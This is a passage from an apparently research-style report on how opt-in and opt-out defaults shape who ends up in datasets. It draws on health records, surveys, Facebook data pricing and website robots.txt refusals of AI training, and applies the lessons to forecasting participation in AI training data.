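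All of these rates leave out people who dropped out before the consent question. The Swiss researchers drew a sample of 25,575 people, and only 18% of them reached that question. Even under the opt-out rule, people willing to share their data would make up about 13% of the original sample. When an AI company puts a consent question at the end of a feedback form, the consent rate also leaves out people who stop before reaching it.

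The default can affect participation less when people feel more strongly about the subject. Lipps and colleagues cite a trial in which 38% of hospital patients accepted an HIV test under opt-in, 51% with an active choice, and 66% under opt-out. The opt-out rule made less difference to people at high risk.

### Health records: what happens under each rule

The fullest evidence comes from health records and includes a randomised comparison of opt-in and opt-out rules. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies in which patients, or people acting for them, decided whether researchers could reuse existing records. Thirteen studies used opt-in, one used opt-out and one used both. Across the opt-in studies, 84% of about 72,400 people agreed. In the single opt-out study, the rate was 96.8%.

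The 84% rate doesn't represent a typical study well, because three large studies supplied more than four-fifths of the people. In those three, people were asked by telephone, in a clinic or during hospital registration. The other ten studies had a combined rate of 66%, which is also the median of the 13 rates. Rates in individual studies ranged from 18.6% to 99%.

The participation rate in the opt-out study depended heavily on how people who did not reply were counted. Researchers in Minnesota wrote to 2,463 patients, asked them to grant or refuse access to their records, and sent up to three reminders. About 82% replied and 3.2% refused. State law counted people who did not reply as consenting, so the participation rate was 96.8%. If the law had counted them as refusing, the rate would have been about 79%.

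The best evidence on the effect of the rule itself is a randomised trial in South Australia by Berry and colleagues (2012). They wrote to 1,129 mothers about linking their children's vaccination and hospital records to monitor vaccine safety. The opt-in rule made 21.3% of the children's records available, and the opt-out rule 95.6%. Under the model of deciders and non-deciders, about 26% of the mothers made their own decision, and 83% of those were in favour. The effect is 1.76 standard deviations, more than twice the average of 0.68 that Jachimowicz and colleagues found for defaults in general.

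### Why a clinician gets a yes and a settings page does not

Opt-in consent averaged 85.5% when someone asked aloud, 90.3% when the question was part of an intake procedure, and 56.5% when the request came by post. Much of the shortfall by post comes from people not replying rather than refusing. In one British asthma study, 1,429 of about 2,500 patients answered a posted request and 1,400 agreed, which is 98% of those who replied but 56% of those who were sent a letter.

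A clinician who waits for an answer avoids the problem of people not replying. Surveys show a similar pattern. Lipps and colleagues cite a German panel in which 97% of people agreed to further contact when an interviewer asked in person, but only 46% did when they filled in the questionnaire alone. Postcards and telephone calls raised the 46% to 72%. In the health review by De Man and colleagues, reminders seem to have helped less than the text suggests. The review gives an average of 75.5% for postal studies that sent reminders, but the counts it lists for those studies work out at 61%, compared with 53% for studies without reminders.

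Participation depends on more than whether people answer a request. Patients may agree because they trust their doctor, hesitate to refuse someone who is treating them, or care about research into their own illness. A clinician can also explain the request in a way that favours agreement. When the medical director of a US health plan wrote to 140 members about a study of painkillers and seizures, about half replied and 26 agreed. That was 18.6% of everyone approached and 36% of those who replied, close to the rate for Apple's prompt.

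When the choice is on a settings page, nobody asks users to make it. If one user in twenty opens the page, an opt-in rule cannot bring in more than 5% of users, even if every user would say yes to a doctor. The same public attitude can therefore produce 84% participation in one setting and a few per cent in another. An AI company that wants the higher figure has to ask people directly and get an answer, and even then it lacks a doctor's standing.

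The scope of the request may also matter. Consent averaged 90.1% in studies that asked for consent to research in general and 79.2% in those that asked about one project. However, the studies that made general requests also tended to ask people in hospitals, so scope may explain little of the difference.

### Which patients agree

De Man and colleagues conclude that opt-in rules produce less representative groups, with more men and more people who are well educated, well off and healthy. Both opt-in studies that tested education found that people who agreed were better educated, but only one of four found a difference between the sexes, and one of two found a difference in income. The results for age were mixed. People who agreed were older in one study, younger in two, and no different in three.

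The most serious difference between people who agree to share their data and people who don't may be their health. In a New Zealand breast cancer registry, about 11% of patients were missing because they had not consented. Cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 13% of the missing patients, compared with 3% of those who consented. The share among all patients was about 4%, and a registry of only consenting patients would miss roughly a third of those whose cancer had spread. Some of the missing patients may never have received a consent form, so staff can create bias when they decide whom to ask.

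There is less evidence on opt-out rules. In the South Australian trial, mothers who opted in were more often older, university-educated and in the top income group, while the opt-out group showed no such pattern. But only 25 mothers opted out, too few to reveal anything but very large differences. In Minnesota, those who refused were more often over 60. The better reason to expect less bias under an opt-out rule is that so few people are missing. When 4% of records are absent, leaving out even unusual patients can change an average only slightly.

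### National health schemes

Australia's My Health Record, an online summary of a person's medical history, began in 2012 as an opt-in system. Six years later, about 6 million people, just under a quarter of the population, had a record. The government then switched to an opt-out rule and created a record for everyone who did not object by 31 January 2019. About 10% objected, so participation rose to 90%. By 2024 there were more than 23 million records. These figures cover records for people's own care, not permission to use them for research.

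In regional trials of the opt-out rule in 2016, only 1.9% of people opted out. The rate was five times as high in the national rollout, which came amid months of public argument about privacy and police access.

England's National Data Opt-out, which began in 2018, is closer to AI training because it covers the use of patients' records for purposes beyond their own care. Fewer than 3% of patients had opted out by the spring of 2021. That summer, a plan to collect family doctors' records in a central database set off a public campaign, and by the autumn the share was about 5%. It was still only a little over 5% in 2023, long after the government had paused the plan, so almost 95% of patients remained included.

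### Choosing a comparison case

The table gathers the cases. An entry in the last column judges how people meet the request, what they give up and who benefits.

| Request | Opt-in | Opt-out | Active choice | People counted | Closeness to AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News of more surveys, Johnson and colleagues | 48% | 96% | 89% in a second experiment | Survey panel members | Low: contact only |
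| The same, plain wording, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 89% | 93% | 93% | Paid online participants | Low: contact only |
| All cookies, Utz and colleagues | Under 0.1% | 10% to 30% with ticked boxes | – | All visitors | Medium: a quick interruption |
| App tracking in the US, Kraft and colleagues | 17% | 74% | 36% of those asked | Advertising traffic | High: a company asks its users |
| Targeted advertising, AdChoices | – | 99.8% | – | Advertisements shown | High for a hidden control |
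| Matching survey answers to records, Fulton | 69% | Nearly 100% | – | People already interviewed | Medium: reuse, but by a public body |
| Further surveys, Lipps and colleagues | 60% | 71% | 63% | People who finished a survey | Low: asks for future effort |
| Children's health records by post, Berry | 21% | 96% | – | All mothers contacted | Medium: reuse for a public benefit |
| Health records, asked aloud, de Man and colleagues | 86% | – | – | Everyone approached | Low, unless a clinic asks |
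| My Health Record, Australia | About 24% | 90% | – | Whole population | Medium: national publicity |
| National Data Opt-out, England | – | About 95% | – | Registered patients | Medium to high: reuse by others |

None of these requests mentioned training a model. *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, by Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, tested the effect of mentioning it by having 157 people each rate 12 imaginary studies. People were slightly more willing to take part if their conversations would be used for model training or personalisation. Longer storage and wider access made them less willing, while anonymising the data or asking for explicit consent made them more willing. Running the model at a company instead of a federal agency did not make them less willing. These are stated intentions about research studies,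 and people often share less or more than they say they will. Still, the results suggest that a forecaster need not lower a predicted participation rate just because the request mentions training.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a language-learning company wants to train a speech model on recordings its million users make in the app. It plans to show a full-screen question with yes and no buttons, and to count anyone who doesn't answer as refusing. Apple's prompt is the natural comparison, and the company can forecast participation using the same steps.

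| Step | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, whom the company may ask | 93% | 93% | 93% | US traffic on Apple devices |
| See the question within three months | 70% | 85% | 95% | Assumption, to replace with the app's own usage figures |
| Press yes | 14% | 36% | 50% | Education apps; all US apps; Brazil |
| Participation rate | 9% | 28% | 44% | Product of the three steps |

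The range is wide because its low end combines all the least favourable values and its high end all the most favourable. An outcome outside it would be surprising, though it isn't a confidence interval. Moving the same opt-in switch to a settings page, with no prompt, would probably lower the participation rate to below 5%, or below 1% if the page were as obscure as the one behind the AdChoices icon.

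Past refusal rates suggest a range of participation rates for an opt-out rule with an email notice and a switch in the settings. Refusals were 2% in the quiet Australian trials, 10% in the national change and 21% for Apple's old device-wide switch. Applied to the 93% of users who are adults, these rates give participation of 91%, 84% and 73% of all users. A company with a poor reputation, or one that changes the rule for existing users amid press coverage, should plan for 73%.

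A small pilot would be enough to replace these borrowed rates. If 1,000 randomly chosen users are asked and 36% agree, the margin of error is about plus or minus three percentage points. The sample has to come from all accounts, because people who open the app on launch day use it more than the rest. Usage also affects how much data is collected. If 28% of users agree and they record twice as much on average as everyone else, they will supply 44% of all recordings.

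## Working out who will be missing from the data

Two consent rules can bring in the same number of people but leave out different ones. To forecast who will be missing, a company needs to know each group's share of the target population and its participation rate under the proposed rule. The groups can be age bands, speakers of a language, or any others the company cares about.

### From participation rates to shares

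A group's share of the people in a dataset is

*s*<sub>g</sub> = *π*<sub>g</sub>*p*<sub>g</sub> ÷ Σ*πp*,

where *π*<sub>g</sub> is the group's share of the population, *p*<sub>g</sub> is its participation rate, and Σ*πp* adds up the same product for every group. That sum is also the overall participation rate.

In a hypothetical example, four in five of a chatbot's users write in the country's main language and one in five write in a minority language. The minority-language users are less willing to share their conversations.

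| | Main language | Minority language | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Participation under an opt-out rule | 96% | 85% | 93.8% |
| Share of participants under an opt-out rule | 81.9% | 18.1% | 100% |
| Participation under an opt-in rule | 12% | 4% | 10.4% |
| Share of participants under an opt-in rule | 92.3% | 7.7% | 100% |

The opt-out rule produces the more representative dataset, even though the gap between the two groups' participation rates is larger under that rule (11 percentage points) than under the opt-in rule (8 points). This is because each group's share of the data depends on the ratio between the rates, not the difference. Minority-language users are 0.89 times as likely as other users to take part under the opt-out rule, but only a third as likely under the opt-in rule. Out of a million users in total, the company would have conversations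 from 170,000 minority-language users under the opt-out rule and 8,000 under the opt-in rule.

These are shares of people. To get shares of the data, the company multiplies each group's product by the average amount its participants supply. If minority-language users write half as much as the others, they supply 10% of the text under the opt-out rule and 4% under the opt-in rule.

### The error in an average

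Companies also use collected data to estimate averages, such as how often people dictate their messages instead of typing them. If *p* is a person's probability of taking part and *y* is the trait, the expected error in the average is

average among participants − average in the population = Cov(*p*, *y*) ÷ *p̄*,

where *p̄* is the mean participation rate. The formula follows from the way participation weights the data. Someone who is twice as likely to take part counts for twice as much, so the average among participants is the mean of *p* × *y* divided by *p̄*. The covariance is the mean of *p* × *y* minus the product of the two separate means. Dividing it by *p̄* leaves the average among participants minus the population average.

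Suppose that 10% of the main-language users and 60% of the minority-language users dictate their messages, which makes 20% of all users. The company would find 19.1% under the opt-out rule and 13.8% under the opt-in rule. The covariance is a little closer to zero under the opt-in rule (−0.0064, against −0.0088), but the error is more than six times as large because the covariance is divided by a participation rate of 0.104 instead of 0.938.

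If a trait is uncorrelated with participation, the expected error is zero, even when only 1% of people take part. The same dataset can therefore be accurate about one trait and badly wrong about another.

The dictation figures are based on the assumption that, within each language, people who dictate are as likely to take part as people who type. Assumptions like this are often wrong. In the New Zealand breast cancer registry, for example, the missing patients more often had advanced disease. A forecast by age, sex or language cannot detect such differences, so it may underestimate the error.

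### How more data can be less representative

In a second invented example, a writing tool has equal numbers of hobby writers and professionals. Under an opt-in rule, 40% of the hobby writers and 30% of the professionals take part. Under an opt-out rule, the rates are 80% and 40%. Switching to the opt-out rule raises overall participation from 35% to 60% but cuts the professionals' share of participants from 42.9% to 33.3%.

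The number of professionals still rises, from 15 to 20 for every hundred users. The switch hurts a company that wants to know what its typical user writes, but helps one that needs as many professional texts as possible. The latter could correct the balance by using fewer of the hobby writers' texts.

The model of people who decide and people who keep the preset explains why the professionals' share fell. These rates imply that 60% of the hobby writers decide for themselves, and two-thirds of those agree. Among the professionals, 90% decide, and two-thirds of those refuse. An opt-out rule adds everyone who never decides, which is 40% of the hobby writers but only 10% of the professionals.

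With *a* as the share of a group who decide and *w* as the share of those who want to take part, moving from opt-in to opt-out multiplies the group's participation rate by

1 + (1 − *a*) ÷ *aw*.

The fraction is the number of people who keep the preset for each person who would opt in. It is 1 for the hobby writers and a third for the professionals. For the chatbot, it is 7 among main-language users and about 20 among minority-language users, which is why the opt-out rule raised the minority's share. In general, switching from opt-in to opt-out raises the share of the group with the higher fraction.

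### Who keeps the default

Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, tested whether some people follow defaults more than others. In one experiment, 825 members of a survey panel answered five questions about money with correct answers, such as which of two credit card debts to pay off first. They chose correctly 78% of the time when the right answer was preselected, 71% with no preselection, and 62% when a wrong answer was preselected. Defaults affected the choices of people in the lower half of a scale combining education, income and occupation more than twice as much as those of people in the upper half. People who knew less about finance or were less comfortable with numbers also followed the defaults more.

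Knowledge seems to account for much of the difference in how strongly the default affected richer and poorer participants. When the team controlled for financial knowledge and skill with numbers, socioeconomic status no longer made a measurable difference. The relevant knowledge depended on the subject. In an experiment on health decisions early in the COVID-19 pandemic, skill with health-related numbers predicted who would resist the default, but financial knowledge did not. For AI training, the relevant knowledge may be of account settings and what a company does with conversations. A poorly paid programmer might be less affected by the default than a wealthy retiree who rarely opens a settings page.

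The pattern also appeared outside experiments. Among 753 American employees who reported that their employer had enrolled them in a pension plan automatically, those lower on the social scale more often kept the preset contribution and investments. But in another of the team's experiments, financial knowledge had an effect and position on the social scale did not. When Johnson, Bellman and Lohse asked people for permission to contact them about health surveys, neither education nor experience changed the default effect. Their request was more like a consent screen than the financial questions were, but the study was small for testing differences between groups.

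A request to train on someone's data has no right answer, unlike most of the financial and health questions. Mrkva and colleagues also included three consumer choices with no right answer, such as which painkiller to buy, and participants of lower socioeconomic status were again more likely to keep the preselected option. The analysis was exploratory, but it makes it less likely that these participants followed the defaults only because they could not work out the answers.

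A company cannot learn much about these differences by asking people how defaults affect them. Participants in the first experiment expected to answer correctly 65% of the time with a helpful default and 64% with a harmful one, so they predicted almost no effect. Surveys of privacy attitudes may be an equally poor guide to who will take part. In the field experiment reported in *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) found that the effort of making a choice affected online data sharing more than users' preferences did.

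If poorer and less educated people keep the default more often, an opt-in rule will tend to leave more of them out of the data than an opt-out rule. This fits the health studies in which people who opted in were better educated. But an opt-out rule won't necessarily make a dataset more representative, because the same people may already be over-represented for another reason.

### Putting a price on Facebook data

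Payment is one such reason. In *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (*Marketing Science*, 2025), business school researchers Tesary Lin and Avner Strulov-Shlain studied how defaults and prices together affect who shares data. The details of the method and the group differences below come from their full 2024 working paper, which reports the same main effects.

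Researchers recruited 5,028 American Facebook users in early 2022, 2,010 through Facebook advertisements and 3,018 through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. Each person put a price on sharing five kinds of data with researchers and advertisers: their profile page, posts, likes, list of friends and followers, and answers to the survey.

For each kind of data, participants saw a list of prices and answered yes or no to each. They then typed the lowest payment they would accept, or said they would not share at any price. The researchers randomly varied the preselected answer and, separately, the price range. In the opt-out version, "yes" was preselected at every price. In the opt-in version, "no" was preselected, and in the active choice version, neither was. The prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100.

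Each participant had a 2% chance that one of their answers would count. A computer drew an offer between $0 and $95, and if the offer was at least as high as the person's stated price, they could download the data, send it in and receive the money. This gave people a reason to state what the data was worth to them, because asking for more could lose them a good offer and asking for less could commit them to a bad one.

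The average price was about $54, counting every answer above $100 as $100. People refused to share at any price in 18% of answers, but only 3.7% of participants refused for all five kinds of data. Refusal was much more common for the list of friends (32%) than for the survey answers (7%), a difference that a single question about "your data" would hide.

In the published version, the opt-out default reduced valuations by 22% compared with opt-in, and the lower price list reduced them by 37% compared with the higher one. Valuations under active choice were between those under the two defaults. The size of the default effect depends on how the analysis treats very high prices and refusals. The 22% comes from a model that caps valuations at $1,000. With a cap of $100, just above the highest offer anyone could receive, the effect is about 10%. In dollars, the default effect was about $5, compared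 with $16 for the price list.

The lower price list also made people more likely to refuse at any price. They did so in 21% of answers, compared with 16% under the higher list. Lin and Strulov-Shlain suggest that the low prices annoyed some people, or that those who wanted far more than $50 chose "never" as a shortcut.

People who put a lower value on their data were younger, poorer and less educated on average, and clicked on more Facebook advertisements. The same traits predicted a stronger response to the design of the question. A design that lowers the price everyone asks for their data can therefore lower it most among people who would have sold cheaply anyway. For the same offer, the company then gets more data, but a larger share comes from groups that were already over-represented.

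This result doesn't isolate the effect of the default, because the researchers measured the groups' response as the gap between the most and least persuasive designs, which differed in both the default and the price list. The effect of the price list alone was clearly larger among people who valued their data less (a correlation of −0.46), but the effect of the default alone was almost unrelated to valuation (−0.04). The experiment is therefore good evidence that persuasive design can distort a sample, but weak evidence that an opt-out default does so by itself.

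### Trading volume for balance

Lin and Strulov-Shlain then used the stated prices to work out who would share at every offer from $25 to $90. At each offer, they compared the design that collected the most data with the design whose participants most resembled the full group of 5,028. The low price list with an opt-out default always collected the most data, but the most representative design changed with the offer.

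They measured bias with an index that combined income, education, age, sex and online activity. In the median comparison, moving to the more representative design reduced bias by 4.76% for every 1% of volume lost. When the company could show different designs to people above and below the middle of the index, the reduction per 1% of volume lost rose by 60%, because the company could encourage one group to share and discourage the other.

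Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) gave averages that are easier to picture, but they appear only in this earlier working paper. Changing the design reduced bias by 46.5% and volume by 7.7%. Using different designs for different people reduced bias by 71.4% and volume by 9.0%.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the company values each quantity. Let *r* be the percentage by which the data gains value when volume rises by 1%, divided by the percentage it gains when bias falls by 1%. The 2024 paper derives an approximate condition for preferring the more representative design:

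*r*(1 − 0.78) − 1.38 < 4.76.

Here 0.78 and −1.38 are the percentage changes in volume and bias when the company raises its offer by 1%. The condition holds if *r* is below about 28, so the company should simply maximise volume only if volume matters far more than balance. But most AI companies do not pay users for their conversations, so the terms that depend on the price have no direct meaning for them.

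Volume and balance conflicted most when few people shared their data. At high offers, the two designs were often the same. Once nearly everyone in the groups that accept low offers has agreed, any further participants must come from the other groups, so collecting more data makes the sample more representative.

Lin and Strulov-Shlain present the experiment as a demonstration of how the conflict arises, not as an estimate of its size elsewhere. That caution is justified because people recruited through Facebook valued their data more than the Prolific participants did and responded less to the design, so studies that rely on paid panels may exaggerate such effects. The Facebook recruits were also unusual, since about 158,000 people saw the advertisement and only about 2,000 finished the study.

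### Why a larger sample does not cure selection

A company with millions of conversations may hope that sheer quantity will make up for the people who are missing. An identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 explains why it often does not. For *n* people who take part out of a population of *N*,

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*) ÷ *n*) × *σ*.

Here *ρ* is the correlation between taking part and the trait across the whole population, and *σ* is the trait's standard deviation. The formula is the covariance formula with each person's actual participation (1 or 0) in place of their probability. If *f* is the fraction who take part, the covariance is *ρ* × *σ* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing by *f* gives Meng's version.

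The sample size appears only relative to the population size. In a random sample, *ρ* is typically only about 1 ÷ √*N*, which cancels the effect of a large population. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, *ρ* is not guaranteed to be that small.

In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) applied the identity to three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. They could measure the error because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, published the number of people vaccinated. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses a round, overestimated it by 14. A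 poll by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 responses was off by 4.2 points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

A rough calculation shows that a little selection is enough to produce a 17-point error in the Facebook survey. The United States had about 255 million adults, so the middle term for the survey is about 32. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no trait is at most 0.5, so an error of 17 points requires a correlation of only about 0.01. That correlation would look negligible in most research, but it is about 170 times what a random sample would typically produce.

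The identity also gives an *effective sample size*, the number of people in a simple random sample that would be just as accurate:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* ÷ (*N* − *n*) × 1 ÷ *ρ*².

With these figures, the effective sample size is about 9. Bradley and colleagues put it below 10 for the Facebook survey in April 2021. The usual margin of error didn't show the problem, because it shrinks as responses accumulate even if the estimate is wrong.

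The small poll did better largely because Ipsos recruited participants by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. In the Facebook survey, people with no education beyond high school made up 21% of the weighted sample but 39% of the population. The Household Pulse survey did adjust for education and race and was still far off, so reweighting on known traits does not fully correct for who is missing.

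The Facebook survey also ran in India, where it had a median of 25,000 responses a week, compared with 2,700 for a survey by the polling firm CVoter. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that the Facebook survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points and CVoter by 14. An earlier version of the paper, from 2023, gives median effective sample sizes of 2 for the Facebook survey and 9 for CVoter.

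A small sample does not in itself make a survey accurate. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. The errors ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 points too high, and the typical survey was wrong by 9.8 points. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized American surveys, and two of them missed the official figure.

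Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey in the United States, respond to an early draft of the critique in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but dispute how much follows from that. They point out that they designed it to detect local changes quickly, and that Meng's identity applies only to averages. To rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did on 27 March 2021, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people, rising to between 15,000 and 20,000 by that summer. They also object that the calculated *ρ* reflects wrong answers as well as who responded.

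The final version of the critique partly supports this. By May, the survey's ranking of the states matched the official one well, with a rank correlation of 0.78, up from 0.31 in March. But the survey overstated how fast vaccination was rising, so its bias affected trends as well as levels.

Both points apply to AI training. A model learns more than averages, and a large collection can teach it a lot about how well-represented groups write. But the same collection may give a badly wrong picture of what all users want, and more conversations from the same kinds of people will not correct it.

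### When an opt-out rule improves representativeness

An opt-out rule can greatly reduce the middle term of Meng's identity, because it can bring in most of the population and not just a large number of people. The rule may also change *ρ*. The two invented examples differ in which of these changes is larger. In these examples, the trait is membership of the group that takes part less, so the error is the gap between that group's share of participants and its share of users.

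| Example and rule | Participation | *ρ* | Middle term | *σ* | Error in the group's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, opt-in | 10.4% | −0.10 | 2.94 | 0.4 | −12.3 points |
| Chatbot, opt-out | 93.8% | −0.18 | 0.26 | 0.4 | −1.9 points |
| Writing tool, opt-in | 35% | −0.10 | 1.36 | 0.5 | −7.1 points |
| Writing tool, opt-out | 60% | −0.41 | 0.82 | 0.5 | −16.7 points |

Under the opt-out rule, the correlation for the chatbot nearly doubles, but the middle term falls by more than nine-tenths. For the writing tool, the correlation quadruples in strength, while the middle term falls by only two-fifths.

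An opt-out rule most reliably makes data more representative when people are missing under opt-in because they never act, and when few people in any group refuse. If at least 85% of every group takes part, each group is at least 0.85 times as likely to take part as any other. Participation rates for health records are probably close to that level under an opt-out rule that few people notice.

An opt-out rule can make the balance worse when refusals are concentrated in a group that is already under-represented, such as professional writers. Public controversy could cause this if it leads one group to object while the rest keep the preset. An opt-out rule can also make the balance worse when the people who keep presets are already over-represented. For instance, a company that pays for data might attract mainly younger and poorer users, and an opt-out default could then add still more of them.

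High overall participation also protects large groups better than small ones. If a fraction *P* of all users take part, the lowest possible share for a group that makes up *π* of the population is

(*π* − (1 − *P*)) ÷ *P*,

or zero if that is negative. At the chatbot's opt-out participation rate of 93.8%, a group that makes up 20% of users cannot fall below 14.7% of participants, even if every refusal comes from that group. A group that makes up 5% of users could disappear entirely. England's national health opt-out excludes a little over 5% of patients, so the overall figure cannot rule out heavy losses among people with a rare disease or members of a small religious community.

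Forecasting these shares requires a larger pilot than forecasting overall participation. In a random pilot of 1,000 chatbot users under the opt-in rule, about 200 would write in the minority language, and perhaps eight of them would agree. The true participation rate among minority-language users could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, so their share of participants could be from 4% to 14%, even if the company knew the other group's rate exactly. The company can narrow this range by inviting extra minority-language users to the pilot, calculating each group's rate separately, and weighting the rates by the groups' true shares of all users.

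## Websites whose hosting platform sets the AI opt-out for them

Unlike patients, survey panels and iPhone users, websites provide direct evidence about AI training, because their hosting or shop platforms set different defaults for refusing it. Some platforms write a refusal into a customer's robots.txt file unless the customer changes the setting (a *vendor default*), while others write one only if the customer switches it on (a *vendor option*). In October 2026, Lawenda looked for both on websites in five countries. Vendor defaults appeared on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, and vendor options on at most 2.1%.

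### Tracing each refusal to its source

Lawenda started from lists of all the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl recorded between July and September 2026, and added domains from other sources to the Polish list. Of these domains, 3,445,751 answered a request. The lists cover from 13% of registered domains in Germany to 31% in Poland. To check what the lists leave out, Lawenda took a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry, which publishes the names of all 493,505 registered .sk domains.

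A site counted as opting out if it published a refusal aimed at AI or at text and data mining. In every country, more than 93% of these refusals relied mainly on robots.txt, either closing the whole site to a named AI crawler or adding a Content Signals line with `ai-train=no`. Robots.txt files that closed a site to all crawlers did not count, because they don't mention AI. Including them would have raised the range of national opt-out rates from 0.70%–3.82% to 1.19%–4.03%.

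Lawenda then compared each robots.txt file with the templates that platforms use and with the files of other sites:

| Source of the refusal | How to recognise it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor default | The file matches a template that includes the refusal unless the owner changes it | The shop platforms Shoptet and IdoSell, the German host PixelX |
| Vendor option | The file matches a template that the owner has to switch on | Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, the AI setting of the website builder Squarespace |
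| Shared file | It matches no template, but at least one other site that opts out has exactly the same file | A plugin or a copied list of crawlers |
| Individual file | It matches nothing else | A file that the owner may have written |

Lawenda identified Shoptet and IdoSell shops from parts of the file other than the AI opt-out, such as the shopping cart addresses, because identifying them by the opt-out would have made every shop appear to opt out. Only the opt-out distinguishes PixelX's file, so the share of PixelX sites that opt out is unknown.

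A language model labelled 300 sites without seeing the results, and its labels agreed with the classification on 299 of them. The method may still have missed some refusals, but a separate check suggests it found at least 76% of them, and probably more.

### How one platform changes a national rate

Across the five countries, 45,837 sites opted out, or 1.33% of those that answered.

| Domains | Sites that opt out | Share of opt-outs from vendor defaults | Share from individual files |
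|---|---|---|---|
| Czech (.cz) | 3.82% | 78% | At most 22% |
| Slovak (.sk) | 2.94% | 71% | 22% |
| Polish (.pl) | 2.08% | 15% to 20% | 42% |
| Hungarian (.hu) | About 1.0% | 15% to 20% | 51% |
| German (.de) | 0.70% | 15% to 20% | 58% |

The Hungarian rate is an estimate from the differences between countries in Lawenda's statistical models.

Shoptet's template produces 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 70% of the Slovak ones. If none of its shops opted out without the template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. Without their own largest sources of opt-outs, the other three countries would have rates between 0.58% and 1.68%, so the Czech and Slovak rates would no longer stand out.

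The platform's refusals account for 2.98% of the listed Czech sites, and about 60% of its Czech shops carry one, so its shops must make up about 5% of the list. A company that hosts one site in twenty can therefore more than quadruple a country's refusal rate. The template has a much smaller effect on the participation rate, lowering the share of listed Czech sites available for training from about 99.2% to 96.2%.

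Controlling for each site's platform in a statistical model removed most of the gap between Czech and Slovak sites and German ones. The Czech difference shrank from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33, and the Slovak difference from 2.36 to 0.38. The Polish difference fell only from 1.50 points to 1.24, but much of it comes from how Lawenda built the Polish list. Only 1.32% of the Polish sites drawn from the same three Common Crawl collections as the other lists opt out, compared with 7.78% of the domains he found by following links.

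National copyright laws seem to matter less than platforms in this comparison. Czech law requires opt-outs for online content to be machine-readable and the Slovak law doesn't specify a form, but the two countries have similar opt-out rates because Shoptet serves both. Five countries are too few to separate the effect of a law's wording from the effects of other differences between the countries.

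Not all of the individual files reflect personal decisions either, since a check labelled 43% of them as generated by software. When trivial differences such as a site's own name are ignored, fewer than one site in 200 in any country had a unique refusal.

### Preset refusals and optional ones

The clearest sign of a default effect is the share of each vendor's sites that carry its refusal:

| Vendor | What the owner has to do to refuse | Sites with the refusal |
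|---|---|---|
| IdoSell | Nothing | 95.2% of 2,558 Polish shops |
| Shoptet | Nothing | 60.3% of Czech, 62.4% of Slovak and 67.0% of Hungarian shops |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Switch it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace | Switch it on | 0.19% |

The gap in AI refusal rates between websites whose platform presets the opt-out and those whose platform leaves it optional is between 1.5 and 2.6 on the arcsine scale that Jachimowicz and colleagues used for yes-or-no choices. This is well above their average of 0.68.

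However, owners choose their platforms rather than being assigned to them at random, and people who build a portfolio on Squarespace may feel differently about AI from people who sell shoes through IdoSell. The comparison may also slightly overstate the effect of the defaults, because a shop owner who replaces the platform's robots.txt no longer counts as one of its customers.

Shoptet provides better evidence, because its default changed while its customers stayed the same. Lawenda looked up archived copies of robots.txt for 25 shops. For 23 of them, the refusal was missing from a copy dated 7 to 18 August 2026 but present in one dated 4 to 17 September. So many shopkeepers are very unlikely to have independently decided to refuse AI training in the same few weeks. They also could not have chosen Shoptet for a preset that did not yet exist. A trial shop that Lawenda opened in November already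 had the refusal selected.

It is less clear why only about 60% of the Czech shops carry the line. About 1% carry one that permits all uses, and the rest have no Content Signals line. Some owners may have cleared the setting, but it is unlikely that two-fifths of them did so within two months. Shoptet may not have applied the preset to every shop. If so, the 60% figure understates how often owners keep the default, and IdoSell's 95.2% is a better estimate. If every IdoSell shop without the refusal lacks it because the owner switched it off, about one in twenty owners changed the preset.

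### Sites that Common Crawl did not record

Lists of websites from Common Crawl rarely include sites that block the archive's crawler, CCBot, so a count of refusals based on such a list misses many of the sites that refuse.

Of the 10,000 domains in the Slovak registry sample, 7,787 responded, and almost three-quarters of those were not on the Common Crawl list.

| Slovak sites in the sample | Number | All opt-outs | Opt-outs that name CCBot | Other opt-outs |
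|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the Common Crawl list | 2,010 | 2.94% | 0.35% | 2.59% |
| Not on the list | 5,777 | 4.78% | 2.75% | 2.03% |
| All | 7,787 | 4.30% | 2.13% | 2.17% |

The true opt-out rate for Slovak sites is probably between 3.87% and 4.78%. The list shows 2.94%, so it misses about a third of the opt-outs. Refusals of CCBot account for the whole difference, since other refusals are about as common on the list as off it. Lawenda says this result is almost true by definition, because a crawler cannot record a site that blocks it. But before this sample, nobody could tell from the list alone how many refusals were missing.

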